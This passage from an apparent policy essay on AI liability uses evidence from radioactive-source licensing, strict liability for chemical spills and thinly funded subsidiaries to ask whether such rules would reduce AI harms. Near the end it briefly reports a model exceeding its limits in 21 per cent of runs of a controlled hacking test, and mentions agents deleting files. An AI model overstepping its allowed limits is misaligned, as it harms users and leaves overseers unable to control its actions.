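Reporting is also uneven. Only 32 of the 145 participating countries reported anything for 2024, and the other 113 may have had nothing to report or may have failed to report it. The total since 1993 grew by 236 between the agency's last two annual releases, well above the usual yearly number, so some of the additions are probably late reports about earlier years.

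*Nuclear Trafficking 2020* (2020), by CNS, an American research centre that studies the spread of weapons, found 167 incidents for 2019 in public sources. Governments reported 189 to the IAEA for that year, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. The similar totals partly support the IAEA's count, but the two databases may not include the same incidents.

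Companies can lose many small radioactive sources even under a licensing system. Researchers at the same centre reported in 2003 that, by the NRC's count, American companies had lost track of nearly 1,500 sources since 1996, and that more than half were never recovered. Most of the lost sources were weak. The NRC still receives reports every year of lost exit signs, gauges and similar devices.

Thefts show more clearly where containment fails. Governments have reported 730 thefts or attempted thefts since 1993, more than half of them during authorised transport. That share has risen to nearly 70 per cent in the past decade, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). In more than 59 per cent of the transport cases, the material has not been recovered, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Sources stay in one place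 for most of their service lives, so these figures suggest that they are safer in locked rooms than in lorries. The rising share may even be good news if it rose because buildings are now harder to break into.

None of this proves that licensing prevents injuries, because nearly every country with many radioactive sources licenses them, leaving few unlicensed countries for comparison. GAO's undercover purchases are in one way better evidence than the incident reports, because the investigators chose how hard to try and the result did not depend on whether anyone noticed a loss.

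### Strict liability and chemical spills

The best evidence on strict liability comes from American pollution law. The federal Superfund law makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst toxic sites, and states have their own laws for other sites. The number of states imposing strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 by 1995. Most of the others required proof of negligence.

Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, counted the spills each state reported to a federal database between 1987 and 1995. For most of the chemicals they studied, states with strict liability had 30 to 70 per cent more spills than similar states without it. On its own, that would suggest strict liability makes companies more careless.

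The next year they tried another explanation, which was that states with many spills had adopted strict liability because of them. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, looked at the number of people injured in spills. Their estimate of the effect changed completely with the method:

| Method | Injuries under strict liability |
|---|---|
| Compare states that have similar industries | More than twice as many |
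| Also allow for lasting differences between states | About 40 per cent more |
| Also model why states adopted strict liability | About half as many |

For the last method, they used each state's past spills, industry, politics and other features to predict whether it would have strict liability. States with more past spills and injuries were more likely to have it. They then used the predicted probability in place of the actual law when estimating injuries.

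This method works only if the features used for the prediction affect injuries solely through the law. That is doubtful for past spills, because a state with many leaky plants one year will probably have them the next. The figure of one half is therefore unreliable. In a separate check, Alberini and Austin looked only at states with strict liability and found that injuries fell by about 10 per cent in the five years after adoption, which is a smaller and more believable effect.

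Comparisons of AI laws will face the same problem. California has most of the leading American AI companies and was early to regulate them, so a simple comparison of states in 2030 could easily find more AI incidents in states with AI laws, just as strict liability seemed to go with more spills.

### Moving the danger to a company with few assets

In 1973 Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and contracted the work out to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the Kepone back to it. Alberini and Austin describe pesticide dust all over the plant's floor and fumes that sometimes stopped traffic outside. Regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32. Allied did pay millions of dollars for its own pollution of the James River.

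If such arrangements are common, strict liability could move dangerous work to companies too poor to be deterred by it. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this effect in the number of small firms that entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when workers were gaining stronger rights to sue over diseases caused by their jobs. These diseases can take decades to appear, and a small firm may have closed by then. Ringleb and Wiggins found that more small firms entered the riskiest industries, and thought that larger companies were splitting off dangerous work to protect their assets.

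Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed that small firms might enter for a more innocent reason. In one of his examples, the damage from an accident is b + βy², where y is the size of a firm's output and b is the damage that even a tiny firm could do. The best size for a firm that pays for its accidents is then:

y = √(b/β)

If a change in the law makes β four times as large, the best firm size halves. Existing firms shrink, which can make room for new ones. Every firm in this example can pay its damages in full, and the change makes the industry safer, so a rise in the number of small firms doesn't prove that anyone is avoiding liability.

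Alberini and Austin's spill data give Ringleb and Wiggins some support. In states with strict liability, 1 per cent more small plants was associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In the negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants. One would expect this pattern if strict liability had moved risky work to small firms, but small plants made up about the same share of industry in both groups of states. In the published version of their paper, Alberini and Austin (2002) suggest that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous. The data also did not show who owned each plant, so some small plants may have belonged to large companies.

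*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) used better data on ownership. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent company is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's toxic site only if the parent itself ran the site. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. The decision gave parents new protection in those regions and changed little elsewhere.

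Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups of regions, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste onto land than the others. These plants did not produce more goods, but they took 15 to 17 per cent fewer steps to make production cleaner. The change was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as the theory of the judgment-proof firm predicts. The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers routine pollution rather than accidents, and a plant can reduce one without reducing the other.

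A more recent study supports the same conclusion. Each additional layer in a chemical company's corporate structure was associated with 39 per cent higher toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons.

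An AI developer could set up a thinly funded subsidiary more easily than a chemical company could, because the subsidiary would not need to own a plant. It could rent computers, license the model from its parent and pay the parent most of its income in fees, leaving little for victims to claim. A developer could also repeat the Kepone arrangement by leaving the riskiest uses of its model to independent start-ups. Rules would encourage this if they made only the deployer liable, but not if they kept the developer liable.

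The Future of Life Institute's test would hold a parent company liable if it manages the AI work day to day, which is close to the test the Supreme Court adopted in *Bestfoods*. Akey and Appel's results suggest that a parent could respond by staying out of daily management and spending less on safety. A legislator could instead make a parent liable whenever it owns most of the subsidiary, or require the subsidiary to carry enough insurance before it runs a powerful model.

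### Frequent AI harms and rare catastrophes

The spill studies are most relevant to frequent AI harms, such as deleted files and small break-ins. The evidence is good enough to support trying strict liability for these harms, but not to predict how many it would prevent.

Current AI statistics can't show whether these rules reduce harm. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 listed 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. The list depends heavily on news reports, and people used AI much more in 2024, so the increase doesn't show whether each use became safer or more dangerous. The incidents of 2026 have a similar problem. Anthropic found some of its own only by searching old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report.

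In a controlled hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits in 21 per cent of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use, since most customers don't ask a model to hack anything. But testers could repeat the test on later models to see whether the rate fell after a new rule.

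The effect of a state's AI law will be harder to measure than that of a city's dog ban. Winnipeg's ban did not change the dogs in Brandon, but a developer that makes its model safer to comply with Illinois law will probably release the same model everywhere. Incidents might then fall equally in states with and without the law, and comparing those states would wrongly suggest that the law had no effect. Rules for businesses that use AI are easier to test, because a business can change its practices in one state alone.

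Even perfect records would show little about whether these rules prevent catastrophes, because catastrophes are rare. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would still be compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a risk as high as 26 per cent a year. If the real risk were 1 per cent a year and a law halved it, researchers would need thousands of years of data to detect the difference. Courts would also learn slowly, because judges learned what a careful dog owner does from many dog-bite cases and would have only one case to learn from after the first AI catastrophe.

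Counts of small incidents can be a misleading measure of the risk of a disaster. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, it had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep a worker off the job, and managers were on board that day to celebrate the record. Preventing falls and crushed fingers had done little to prevent a blowout. An AI company could likewise stop its agents from deleting files without reducing the chance that a model would help someone build a biological weapon.
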